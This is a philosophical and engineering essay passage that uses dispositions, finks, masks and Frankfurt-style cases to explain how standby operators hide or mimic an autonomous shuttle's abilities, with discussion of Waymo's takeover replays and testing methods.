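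Smith and Vihvelin can reply that the ropes are holding Ben, whereas Black's device is doing nothing to Jones. Whittle answers with an oven whose "on" switch sets off a self-destruct mechanism. The mechanism has always been idle, but only because nobody has ever switched the oven on, and the oven can't heat food. When we ask what the oven would do if it were switched on, we therefore can't assume that the mechanism would stay idle. Likewise, the shuttle's operator has been idle all morning because no crate has appeared, so we can't assume that the operator would stay idle when we ask what the shuttle would do if one did.

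Yishai Cohen describes a case in which an idle intervener seems to give someone an ability. Julie stands on a cliff, and an injured camper lies across a gap too wide to jump. Black, hundreds of miles away, will make a bridge appear if he detects a sign that she is about to decide to step towards the camper. Julie knows this, but walks away because she doesn't want to miss a concert. Surely she could have helped, but that is true only if Black would have acted on the sign. We therefore can't imagine him idle when we ask what she could have done. Cohen sees no relevant difference between Julie's Black and Jones's, so if we imagine Black acting in her case, we must also imagine him acting in Jones's. Jones then lacks the wide ability to do otherwise. Cohen's conclusion is compatible with Jones being responsible, as Frankfurt thought.

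Smith's version has trouble with interveners inside the agent. Cohen and Handfield use another of Frankfurt's characters, the willing addict. Her craving is strong enough to force her to take a drug, but she always chooses to take it before that happens. She seems as responsible as Laertes. To say that she could have abstained, Smith would have to treat her addiction as a fink or mask of an ability she still has. Cohen and Handfield deny that a thing's dispositions can have finks or masks internal to that thing, so they conclude that the addiction has removed the ability. Their denial is still disputed. But if Smith insists that she has the ability, he must say the same of an addict who fights the craving and always loses, and who seems blameless.

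Their argument bears on how an assessor treats protection built into the machine. If the manufacturer adds a radar unit that brakes for any object the cameras miss, and the unit is a lasting part of the vehicle, it changes what the vehicle itself is disposed to do, even on days when the unit never activates.

Clarke's objections concern trying. A medieval knight cannot look for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is. But if he tried to, he might well succeed, so Vihvelin's analysis seems to credit him with the ability. In another review of *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, Pulman (2014) objects that trying is usually the beginning of an action and so can't be what triggers it. When a queen tries to kill a king by pouring poison in his ear, the pouring is already part of the killing.

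A driving model with a blind spot resembles the knight. The brakes would work if the model sent a braking command for a dark crate, but it never sends one, because nothing in it registers the crate as a reason to stop. A manufacturer might say that the shuttle can stop for dark crates, meaning that it would stop if the model commanded it to. This is true of the brakes but doesn't show that the model is receptive. The trigger in a test therefore has to be the crate itself rather than a braking command.

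### The surgeon and the swimmer

Most of these objections concern what someone can do in a particular situation. Neil Levy goes further and argues that an idle outsider can change an agent's own capacities. Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* uses the term "Frankfurt enabler" for an outsider who is ready to make an agent able to do something if a signal comes. Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* quotes Levy's main example.

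Jillian, a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water, sees a child drowning. Her fear would overwhelm her if she attempted a rescue, though she wrongly believes that she could manage it. Without her knowledge, a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that lets him monitor her brain. If she decides to rescue the child, he will dampen her fear, and she will succeed. Suppose she doesn't try, and the child drowns. Levy judges that she is responsible for the death, and that she would not have been without the surgeon. The surgeon never dampened her fear, so his presence alone seems to have given her the ability to save the child.

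Levy uses this against Frankfurt. If an idle surgeon can add a capacity, an idle Black might remove one, so we can't assume that Jones is as responsible with Black there as without him. According to Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Levy argues that people are inconsistent because they accept that idle interveners can make us gain such capacities but not that they can make us lose them. He attributes this to a mistaken belief that mental capacities depend only on what is inside a person.

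Jillian's case is the closest match in this literature to an operator who is ready to step in for a brittle machine. She has a weakness that would make her fail, and someone stands ready to prevent it. If Levy is right, the operator's presence could give the driving model a capacity to respond to crates.

Cova describes two ways of resisting Levy. Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that Jillian gains any ability of the kind that grounds responsibility. Clarke, in an earlier paper, grants that she may gain one but denies that Black can take one away. Cova leans towards combining these replies, and explains why Jillian's responsibility changes. Without the surgeon she fails only to *try* to help, since she could not have succeeded, whereas with the surgeon she fails to help. Her omission changes because she has a new possibility, which she can have without a new ability. If she carried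 a potion that temporarily suppressed her phobia, she would have the possibility of saving the child, but she would gain the ability only by drinking the potion.

Cova adds that Jillian already has the more basic ability to respond to reasons, and uses it every day. Her phobia masks this ability in deep water, and the surgeon would prevent that.

On Fara's account, however, being able to do something is being disposed to succeed when one tries. With the surgeon watching, Jillian would succeed whenever she tried, so someone who accepts this account will find it hard to say that she has a mere possibility. It may be best to say, in Whittle's terms, that she lacks the global ability to rescue people from deep water but has the local ability to do it with the surgeon watching.

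We can judge the shuttle case without settling this, because an operator who brakes does something different from the surgeon. The surgeon would remove Jillian's fear, and she would then swim out herself. The operator would stop the shuttle even though the model was still driving it towards the crate. The operator is more like a lifeguard who will swim out in Jillian's place, which improves the child's chances but gives Jillian no ability, global or local.

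Some operators would resemble the surgeon. Suppose the operator saw a dark shape and switched on the shuttle's floodlight, so that the model's cameras picked up the crate and the model braked. The model would then be responding to the crate with its own detection skills, much as Jillian would be using her own stroke. Even so, the accurate claim would be that the model stops for dark crates when somebody lights them.

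### The dilemma for the shuttle

The assessor faces a problem whether or not idle interveners count. If they don't, the operator earns the shuttle no credit on trips without a takeover, which are nearly all of them. A company could then cite a year without takeovers as proof that the operator never contributed to the service's safety. But if idle interveners do count, the machine seems to gain a capacity it lacks, and would lose it whenever the operator stepped off the shuttle.

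The problem arises because the assessor is trying to give one answer for two different things, the model and the whole shuttle, including its operator. To assess the model, the assessor should imagine it meeting the crate without help. To assess the shuttle, the assessor should imagine the operator doing whatever that person really would do. Neither score depends on whether a hazard turned up, so even on a trip without one, the operator counts towards the shuttle's score but not the model's.

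But calling the operator part of the system doesn't by itself show that someone who did nothing all day contributed to its control. Nine years after introducing Black, Frankfurt gave a reason to think that such an operator does contribute.

### The coasting driver

Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* quotes an example from Frankfurt's 1978 essay *The Problem of Action*. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so may never touch the controls. Frankfurt says the driver still guides the car's movement, because the driver is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. On this view, readiness to intervene is a form of control even when no intervention is needed.

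If the driving model takes the place of gravity, the example supports counting a standby operator, but it also limits what the operator's presence can show. The driver's readiness makes the descent controlled, but nobody would say it gives gravity an ability to steer. Similarly, the operator's readiness can make the shuttle's journey controlled without giving the model any ability to detect crates.

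Di Nucci thinks that the coasting driver example undermines Frankfurt's earlier argument against the principle of alternate possibilities. If an action is a movement under the agent's guidance, then nothing that happens after Black takes over Jones's brain is Jones's action, because Jones is no longer guiding it. Treating Jones as the agent would be like blaming the baton instead of the policeman who swings it. So Jones could have avoided performing the action, and the example of Jones and Black no longer refutes the principle. Di Nucci also observes that on the guidance view Black seems to take part even when he stays idle, since he keeps the power to intervene.

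The baton comparison helps with the shuttle case whether or not it refutes Frankfurt. An assessor who credits the model with the operator's braking makes the same mistake as someone who blames the baton.

Di Nucci's remark about Black brings out a tension, because Frankfurt treats one idle person as irrelevant and another as in control. One way to ease it is to separate the questions Frankfurt was asking. With Jones, he asked why a particular action happened, and Black is no part of the explanation. With the car, he asked whether someone was controlling a movement while it went on, which depends partly on what the driver would do if the car began to drift. An assessor who approves a shuttle service is asking about control.

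Frankfurt's two conditions also exclude some operators. Someone asleep in the seat is not prepared to intervene, and someone who is alert but always notices the crate a second too late is not in a position to intervene effectively. The Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg had a person on board, but that alone doesn't show that anyone was guiding it in Frankfurt's sense. The coasting driver also has an easier job than the operator, because a hill is usually predictable, whereas a model can drive well for weeks and then fail on an object that looks harmless.

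Because Frankfurt asks only that the driver be able to intervene "more or less effectively", readiness comes in degrees, and the catch rate is a way to measure them. If an operator catches 60 per cent of the model's failures, the system should get 60 per cent credit on a quiet trip. Quiet trips don't reveal the catch rate, because a vigilant operator and a sleeping one would both leave the pedal alone until a crate appeared.

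## Wording the test so that masks and finks do not mislead

An assessor has to stage hazards to measure a catch rate, and a staged hazard always differs from an ordinary one. The assessor must therefore decide what has to stay the same between the test and an ordinary trip. Philosophers who tried to repair the simple conditional analysis faced a similar choice, and each repair suggests a different instruction for a tester. Applying these repairs to the shuttle is again an inference.

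### Keeping the causal basis in place

Lewis's reformed analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* asks what a thing would do if it kept its causal basis. With its conditions on timing and causation included, it runs:

*At time t, a thing x is disposed to give response r to trigger s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B, and there is some later time t′, such that: if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and B together would be an x-complete cause of x giving r.*

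Each part guards against a particular mistake.

- *x has B at t.* The basis has to be there before the trigger arrives. Martin's dead wire fails this condition, because it gains its basis only when a conductor touches it. So does an operator who starts watching the road when the test begins.
- *x keeps B until t′.* The basis has to last as long as the response takes. The operator must notice the crate, move a foot and hold the pedal down, and a distraction at any point could interrupt this.
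- *s and B would cause the response.* Lewis considered requiring only that x would respond if it kept B, and rejected it. Suppose a sorcerer would make a tough glass fragile the moment something hit it. The glass would break while keeping its colour, but its colour would have nothing to do with the breaking. Similarly, an assessor who keeps the software version constant and sees the shuttle stop has not shown that the software stopped it.
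- *The cause is x-complete.* B has to include everything that x itself contributes, although outside factors may contribute too. Suppose the model always registers dark crates, but acts on the information only in a demonstration mode that comes on during tests. Registering the crate is part of the cause of the stop, but on ordinary trips the shuttle lacks the rest.

The sorcerer's glass would not break if struck, but it would break if it were struck and kept its fragile structure. Lewis points out that both conditionals can be true, since the second involves a more far-fetched situation. So when a component fails a test, the assessor needs to find out whether its basis survived the trigger before concluding that it never had the disposition.

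Lewis also described a case in which the simple analysis gives the right answer but the test result is still misleading. Suppose a glass is fragile because of one structure, B1, but would change to another fragile structure, B2, if something hit it. The glass is fragile and would break, but the breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before the blow. The shuttle would resemble this glass if it normally detected people with its cameras but switched to a backup radar whenever someone stepped out close in front of it. An assessor who stepped out would see it stop but would have tested only the radar. If the company later removed the radar, the result would be no evidence about the cameras.

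The assessor should hold fixed how closely the operator was watching, how tired they were and what they expected to happen, and let everything else about them change as it normally would. Lewis warned against holding everything about the thing fixed. If something hit a glass and nothing intrinsic to the glass changed, the glass would keep its fragile structure, but it would not bend, compress or vibrate, and so it would not break. Similarly, a shuttle operator frozen in the state of a second before the crate appeared would be exactly as attentive as before, but could not look at the crate or move a foot. A frozen driving model would still be processing its last image of an empty road.

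Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, offers a way to tell which changes to allow. We are to imagine that the trigger and the basis are "otherwise independent", meaning that they affect each other only through the interaction that produces the response. That interaction may alter the basis, just as breaking destroys a glass's structure. The test can therefore allow the operator's attention to jump to the crate, because that is how the operator comes to brake. It should not allow a jump that happens because the assessor is holding a clipboard, since that change does not come from the interaction between the operator and the crate.

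### Why masks and mimics are harder

Keeping the basis in place does not help with masks, because a mask does not change the basis. The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions uses the example of a glass in packing material. If struck, the glass would keep its molecular structure and still not break. Lewis's analysis therefore seems to imply that the glass is not disposed to break when struck, although most people would say it is.

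Commentators disagree about whether Lewis's analysis also fails for mimics, partly because they use different examples. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a sturdy gold chalice and an angel who dislikes it and would shatter it if anyone dropped it. According to the entry, Lewis's analysis gives the right verdict, because no intrinsic property of the chalice helps to cause the shattering. The 2018 revision considers the styrofoam dish, whose structure produces the sound that brings the Hater of Styrofoam. An intrinsic property of the dish therefore helps to cause the breaking, so the dish seems to meet Lewis's conditions.

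An operator who brakes on seeing the crate is like the angel, since the driving model contributes nothing to the stop. An operator who brakes only after seeing that the shuttle isn't slowing is like the Hater, since the model's inability to detect the crate is one of the causes of the stop. On a literal reading of Lewis's analysis, the vehicle would then be disposed to stop for dark crates *because* it cannot detect them.

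Lewis's point that fragile things break by a direct and standard process suggests writing the process into the response, so that the test requires the shuttle to stop because its own software detected the crate and applied the brakes. This wording also excludes a mimic that does not involve the operator. If an assistant pushes the crate into the road, the model may brake for the assistant, whom it recognises as a pedestrian.

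For masks, Lewis suggested making the trigger more specific, so that a poison is disposed to kill those who swallow it *without its antidote*. He thought the choice between this description and talk of masking might be only a matter of bookkeeping. As the 2018 entry explains, critics think his suggestion conflicts with his own principle that duplicates share their dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is plainly disposed to break when struck, so by that principle the packed glass must be too. Lewis therefore can't say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing.

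Schlosser extends the independence condition to deal with both masks and mimics by having us imagine that the trigger affects the response only by interacting with the basis. Under that condition, the packed glass would break, but an iron pot with a grenade attached that explodes when the pot is hit would not. For the shuttle, this means that the crate may cause a stop only through the model's own detection and braking. An assessor should find and close every other route from the crate to the brakes.

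### Counting cases

Fara's *Dispositions and habituals* (2005) starts from the observation that many dispositions often fail to show. For example, pastries that a baker has lacquered for display do not go bad. Fara's analysis uses *habituals*, sentences about what something generally does. "John walks to school" can be true even if John takes the bus in heavy rain, though not if he usually drives. Fara holds that a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it responds to that trigger, where "responds" is a habitual and so allows for exceptions.

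The phrase "in virtue of" rules out accidents. It may always rain when someone leaves the house, without the person or the weather having any disposition to bring this about. The phrase also helps with the shuttle, because "The shuttle stops for dark crates" may be a true habitual but is not true in virtue of any property of the driving model. Habituals are still a problem for testers because they don't specify how many exceptions are too many, or whether the exceptions may all be of one kind. "The model brakes for obstacles" could be true even if the model never brakes for a dark crate.

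In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the loose generalisation with a proportion. They argue that conditional analyses face problems besides finks and masks, such as explaining how one thing can be more disposed to do something than another. On their proposal, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the trigger occurs. If the trigger is dropping a glass, the cases differ in the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor and so on. A glass with a sorcerer or packing material nearby is still fragile because it would break in enough of the other cases. A glass that would break in a greater proportion of cases is more fragile.

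This is close to how engineers already report reliability, and it explains what it means to say that one operator is readier than another. It is hard to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give each. Suppose a driving model stops for every bright object and for no dark one. In a test with 100 objects, the same model stops for 95 per cent of them if 5 are dark, but for only half if 50 are dark. An assessor should therefore state the mixture of cases and report a separate proportion for any kind of case where there might be a blind spot.

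No assessor can run every case, and Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that Manley and Wasserman's cases have to be maximally specific, which would make the set enormous. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, instead holds that any case in which the thing meets the trigger in the stated circumstances can count, and that the tester needs only a suitably large set of them. The size of that set depends on the disposition. Investigating a coin's disposition to land heads takes fewer throws than investigating a thousand-sided die's disposition to land on one particular side.

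Turyn uses sets of cases to define a mask. Suppose a glass would break in 50 per cent of falls in an ordinary kitchen, and in 20 per cent if someone wrapped it in bubble wrap. The bubble wrap is a mask because it is present and its presence helps to cause the difference. A mask can also reduce the severity of the response, so that the glass chips instead of shattering. Several things follow for the shuttle:

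- An operator who prevents 60 per cent of the model's collisions masks its failures, even though the other 40 per cent still happen. A collision during a test therefore doesn't prove that nothing was masking.
- An operator who brakes late, so that the shuttle hits the crate at walking pace, masks the failure in part. The assessor should record the speed of impact as well as whether there was one.
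- An operator masks the model's blind spot even on a trip with no crate, just as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass that nobody drops.
- A response can fail to appear purely by chance. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. If a model brakes for a crate in nine runs and misses it in the tenth, the miss alone does not show that something interfered.

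Comparing runs with and without the suspected mask is more informative than studying any single run, however closely.

### Putting the circumstances into the trigger

Choi and Gundersen keep the simple conditional analysis by including the absence of finks, masks and mimics in the trigger, as they do with the packed glass. The 2018 encyclopedia entry lists as an advantage that they can treat all the interferences in the same way, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each.

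A test protocol works in a similar way. It lists the conditions under which the shuttle must stop, and the result applies only under those conditions. The method suits requirements that name a trigger and a response, such as "brakes when a dark crate lies in the lane", better than it suits everyday words. Hájek argues that the familiar finks refute the simple conditional as an account of words like "live", but not as an account of explicit phrases such as "disposed to conduct when touched". "Responsive" is a word like "live", so an assessor who finds it in a requirement should replace it with a list of triggers and responses.

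Turyn objects that such a list would never be complete, because infinitely many things could mask a disposition. A general clause such as "under normal conditions" would shorten it but could be empty. "The model brakes for crates unless something prevents it" can just mean that the model brakes for crates unless it doesn't. Requiring ideal conditions is no better, because a sheet of paper would break if someone dropped it in conditions ideal for breaking it, and nobody would call paper fragile.

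An assessor can list the interferences that are likely on this route with this crew, though not every possible one, and compare runs with and without each. If a new one turns up later, such as an overhead speaker that warns passengers of obstacles, the old result doesn't cover it.

### Turning masks into settings

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) treats the mask as a variable that a tester can set. A causal Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with probabilities for how strongly the causes influence the effects. On this analysis, a kind of object has a disposition if bringing about the trigger makes the response more likely in at least one set of circumstances. For example, dropping a glass that has an internal support may not make it more likely to break, but dropping it does if the variable for the support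 is set to "absent". The glass therefore counts as fragile with or without the support, although it shows its fragility only when the support is absent.

Gebharter and Fischer require the tester to *set* the circumstances, not merely observe them. Observed circumstances can carry information about other causes. Suppose the operator brakes only when the model would fail. In the shuttle whose model handles 900 hazards in 1,000 and whose operator catches 60 of the other 100, the operator leaves the pedal alone in 940 cases, and the shuttle stops in 900 of them, or 96 per cent. The model handles only 90 per cent of hazards by itself, so an assessor who looked only at the cases without braking would overrate it, because the operator's inaction is partly an effect of the model's success. In the shuttle whose model handles 200 hazards in 1,000 and whose operator catches 95 per cent of the rest,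 the operator leaves the pedal alone in 240 cases. The shuttle stops in 200 of those, or 83 per cent, although the model's true rate is 20 per cent.

Their treatment of the styrofoam dish shows how holding a middle link of a causal chain fixed can change a test's result. Striking the dish makes no difference to whether it breaks if the tester holds fixed what the Hater does, but it does make a difference if the Hater is free to react. In the shuttle, a test that keeps the operator's foot off the pedal measures only the model's response to the crate, while a test that leaves the operator free measures the response of the whole shuttle. Lewis's warning about freezing too much therefore applies to a test of the whole shuttle, but an assessor testing only the model wants to prevent the operator from reacting.

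The definition is too lenient as a pass mark. It requires only one set of circumstances in which the trigger raises the probability of the response, so a model that brakes for dark crates under a floodlight would count as disposed to brake for them. Gebharter and Fischer also conclude that finks are a kind of mask, and that Martin's dead wire was conductive all along. By the same reasoning, an operator who becomes alert only during tests was ready all along. Turyn objects that treating finks as masks loses explanatory and predictive power. In this case, we could not distinguish an operator who was ready all along, and will probably catch the next crate, from one who became alert only for the test and may miss it.

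Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, keeps finks and masks apart by putting them in different equations. Friend's example is buoyancy. Each variable has the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

*rises = buoyant × in liquid*

If someone ties the object to a weight, the equation for rising gains another factor:

*rises = buoyant × in liquid × (1 − weighted)*

A fink appears in a separate equation, because being in the liquid changes whether the object is buoyant, for example by corroding it. (Friend calls this a "reverse-cycle fink" and uses "fink" for when the liquid makes the object buoyant.) On Friend's analysis, a thing has a disposition if setting the other variables in the true equation to suitable values would recover the simple equation. For the buoyant object, setting *weighted* to 0 does this.

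Equations of this kind also imply that the object would not rise if it were not in the liquid. This helps to exclude what Gabriele Contessa calls tricks, such as an object that rises because someone is pulling it up on a fishing line. A shuttle test has the same problem if the shuttle would stop at that place anyway, perhaps to let passengers off. A few runs over the same stretch without the crate would reveal this.

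Equations alone can't exclude every mimic. A heavy object might rise because it reacts chemically with the liquid, and the reaction would depend on the liquid just as buoyancy does. Friend therefore also requires the relationship to hold because of the right underlying process, a condition close to Lewis's requirement of a direct and standard process.

Friend also notes that a masked disposition often leaves traces. For example, a buoyant object tied to a weight still pulls on the string. When an operator brakes first, the log may show that the model had already registered the crate and begun to slow the shuttle. The absence of such traces is weaker evidence against the disposition, since an alert operator may brake before the model begins to respond.

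### One act that masks and mimics

Friend's equations show why the operator's braking counts as both a mask and a mimic. Let *crate* be 1 if there is a crate in the road, *model* be 1 if the model would brake for it, and *operator* be 1 if the operator brakes in time. Assume that the shuttle either stops or hits the crate. Then:

*hits = crate × (1 − model) × (1 − operator)*

*stops = crate × (model + operator − model × operator)*

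The equation for hitting has the same form as the one for the weighted object. The factor (1 − *model*) represents the machine's disposition to fail, and the operator corresponds to the weight, so the operator **masks** the machine's disposition to drive into crates. In the equation for stopping, the operator provides a second way to get the result that a responsive machine would produce, and so **mimics** a responsive machine.

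Both descriptions refer to the same press of the pedal. Whenever there is a crate, *hits* and *stops* add up to 1, so whatever lowers one raises the other. An assessor who reports both that the shuttle had no collisions and that it stopped every time has reported the same evidence twice. If *operator* is 1, the shuttle stops regardless of what the model would have done, so the run gives no information about the model. If the assessor sets *operator* to 0, that removes both the mask and the mimic, and *stops* equals *crate × model*. Averaged over many hazards, the equation for *stops* becomes the earlier formula R = m + (1 − m)c.

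### Sorting a misleading result

To sort a result, the assessor first names the component under test and its causal basis, and then works through the questions below.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Example in the shuttle | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger, or a sign that it is coming, remove the component's basis? | Fink | The crate appears so suddenly that a separate monitoring program restarts the cameras, and a model that was about to brake does nothing. | Check the state of the cameras before and during the run, and repeat it with the monitoring program off. |
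| Does the trigger, or a sign that it is coming, give the component a basis that it lacked? | Reverse fink | An operator who usually chats to passengers sees a clipboard and starts watching the road. | Remove the signs of a test. |
| Does the trigger swap one working basis for another? | Basis swap | A person steps out close in front, and the shuttle changes from cameras to a backup radar. | Test the cameras and the radar separately. |
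| Does the basis stay while something else blocks the result? | Mask | The operator brakes, so a model that would have hit the crate does not. | Compare runs with and without the operator's braking. |
| Does something else produce the result? | Mimic | The operator brakes, so a model that ignores the crate seems to stop for it. | Make the same comparison, and check what the model detected. |
| Does the result vary when nothing else does? | Chance | The model misses one crate in twenty on identical runs. | Run more trials and report the proportion. |

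One run can belong in several rows. Turyn describes a novice sorcerer who doubts his spell and wraps a glass in bubble wrap before dropping it, then casts the spell successfully. The wrapping masks the glass's fragility until the spell removes that fragility. Similarly, an operator may notice the clipboard, start watching the road and brake for the crate. The test has then acted as a reverse fink on the operator, and the operator's braking has masked the model's weakness and mimicked a strength. Hiding the clipboard would show how the operator behaves on an ordinary day, but the operator might still cover for the model. Disabling the pedal would expose the model's weakness but would not test the operator's readiness.

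The assessor therefore needs a separate claim for each test. A claim about the model might read: "With this software, the cameras in their ordinary state and nobody else braking, the model detects a dark crate in the lane in daylight and brakes for it in at least 95 runs out of 100." A claim about the shuttle might read: "With this operator aboard, midway through an ordinary shift and with no sign of a test, the shuttle stops for the same crate in at least 95 runs out of 100, whoever brakes." The claim about the model is harder to test safely, because the assessor has to exclude the help of the operator, who is there to prevent accidents.

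## Testing the machine without the operator's cover

To learn what the driving model would do by itself, engineers can run it in parallel while a person drives, replay past takeovers in simulation, or remove the operator, first on a closed course and later in service. Running the model in parallel is the least realistic of these methods, and removing the operator in service is the most realistic. The risk increases with the realism.

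### Running the model in parallel

In parallel running, which engineers often call shadow mode, a person drives the shuttle. The model receives the same camera images and computes steering and braking commands, but the commands go to a log instead of the wheels and brakes. If a dark crate turns up, engineers can tell from the log whether the model would have braked.

The light, the weather, the sensors and the traffic are all real, and the driver's braking can't hide a missing command. But the model's commands have no effect, so the trip is never quite the one the model would have made. If the driver reaches the crate at 10 km/h and the model would have reached it at 20, the model has longer to detect the crate than it would have had alone. The model's small steering errors never add up, because the driver keeps the shuttle in its lane. Other road users react to the driver's choices, not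 the model's. Once the driver starts to brake, the model receives images from a shuttle that is already slowing, and may issue no command because the situation no longer calls for one.

The log is therefore good evidence only up to the moment when the model would have acted differently from the driver. It can show that the model detected a crate at 15 metres, but it is weaker evidence that the shuttle would have avoided it.

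The assessor also needs a standard for the right response. The assessor can review the recordings afterwards, list the hazards that were really there, and score the model against that list. This is better than counting how often the model agrees with the driver, which treats the driver's mistakes as correct. If both miss the crate, for example, that counts as agreement.

### Replaying takeovers

Replay uses trips on which an operator took over from the driving software. Engineers load the vehicle's position, speed and sensor records from the takeover into a simulator and let the software continue driving. If the simulated vehicle hits something, the operator was probably masking a failure.

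*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) is a detailed example from Alphabet's robotaxi company. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles that they drove with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

The cars touched another vehicle or person 20 times, and the replays produced contact in another 27 cases. In two of the 20, the operator had already taken over, and the replay predicted a moderately worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, or 47 in all. None would be likely to cause severe injuries.

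| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles collide at an angle while crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Vehicles going the same way scrape sides | 1 | 9 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist bumps into the stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

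The operators hid some kinds of contact more than others. Judging by the actual contacts alone, the cars' main problem was other drivers running into the back of them. Only one actual contact was an angled collision, but angled collisions make up 15 of the 47 contacts in total. An operator can brake for a lorry that has run a stop sign, but can do little about a car coming up from behind. The operators also hid a larger share of the serious contacts. Of the 17 contacts that carried some risk of injury, 13 were simulated, compared with 16 of the 30 too slight to injure anyone.

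Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software version that had been driving at the time. Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve its later versions, so replaying them with the latest version could have been misleading. An assessor who accepts a replay on updated software may be testing it on the same events that were used to improve it.

### What replay assumes about other people

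Replay is used to work out what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, which requires deciding what else would have been different. Waymo first assumed that other road users would have moved exactly as recorded. The simulator moved the Waymo car as its software would have driven it and checked whether the car overlapped with their recorded positions.

Replaying other road users' recorded movements unchanged can produce collisions that would never have happened. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow. In the replay, the Waymo car slows down and the car behind drives through it, though a real driver would probably have braked. Lewis's warning about holding too much fixed applies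 to other road users as well as to the thing under test.

When the simulated car's position overlapped another road user's, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded movements with those of a behavioural model. The models, calibrated on real collisions and near misses, predicted when a person would react and how hard they would brake or swerve. For simplicity, each model produced a single response to a given situation, although real reaction times vary. If nine drivers in ten would stop in time, a replay of this kind may record no collisions at all, although about one case in ten would really end in one. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers simulated without a collision might have ended in one if the other driver had been distracted.

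Schwall and colleagues sometimes assumed that the other person would not react at all. One night a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. They judged from its driver's behaviour that the driver was badly impaired or tired, so in the replay the other vehicle did not react and hit the Waymo car at 29 mph after it had braked to a halt. The assumption is reasonable, but it determines whether the event counts as a collision.

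Even a low rate of such errors could matter a great deal. The replays showed no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of takeovers, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If the simulator had wrongly cleared one in a thousand of them, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found. The true error rate may be far lower, since only a tiny fraction of takeovers involved safety. But an assessor should ask how many of the cleared takeovers were close calls, and how many would become collisions if the other driver reacted half a second later.

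### Why early takeovers erase the evidence

Replay also depends on when the operator acts. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. Driving model A detects dark crates from 12 metres away and brakes in time, while driving model B never detects them.

An alert operator sees a crate 25 metres ahead and brakes at once, and the shuttle stops about 19 metres short of it. Neither model would have issued a braking command by then, so the two logs would be identical. Replay can't easily distinguish the models either. Model A would have detected the crate in images taken from 12 metres away, but the cameras never got that close. The simulator would have to generate those images, and the test result would depend on them.

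Now suppose the operator waits until the crate is 8 metres away. By then Model A would have been braking for 4 metres, and Model B would have done nothing. The log is now enough to distinguish the models, but at full speed the operator has only about a third of a second to spare. The takeovers that reveal most about the model are therefore the most dangerous, and a cautious operator, who acts as a Preemptor in Vihvelin's sense, leaves the least evidence. Assessors can record how far away each hazard was at the takeover, treat early takeovers as giving no information about the model, and stage the same hazards on a closed course, but they should not ask operators to wait longer on public roads.

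### Withdrawing the operator

On a closed course, the assessor can put a foam crate in the lane and let the shuttle drive at it with nobody touching the pedal. The test uses the real vehicle, brakes and software, and how close the cameras get to the crate depends on the model. This sets the mask to "absent", as Gebharter and Fischer's analysis requires. If an engineer keeps a remote stop button for safety, the assessor has to log every use, because the button is another possible mask.

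A closed course tests only the hazards that someone thought to include, and a test track is tidier than a road. Takeover records are a good source of hazards, and Waymo adds its takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing later software. But once engineers have tuned a model until it passes the library, passing is weak evidence that it can handle other hazards. The assessor should withhold some hazards from the engineers and vary the size, colour and position of the others. The shuttle might also behave differently because it is on a test track, which a later section discusses.

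Withdrawing the operator in service keeps the real traffic and its variety of hazards. It also removes the protection along with the mask, so a company needs good evidence from the safer methods before trying it. A small trial provides little evidence about rare failures. Waymo's cars had one contact in 65,000 driverless miles, when another vehicle ran into the back of one of them. The miles with operators had 46 actual and simulated contacts, about 7.5 per million miles. At that rate, 65,000 miles would produce half a contact on average, with a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The trial was consistent with the replays, but also with a rate several times higher or lower.

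Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than 4,000 times the 2020 figure. Waymo's analysis of five metropolitan areas found that its driverless cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

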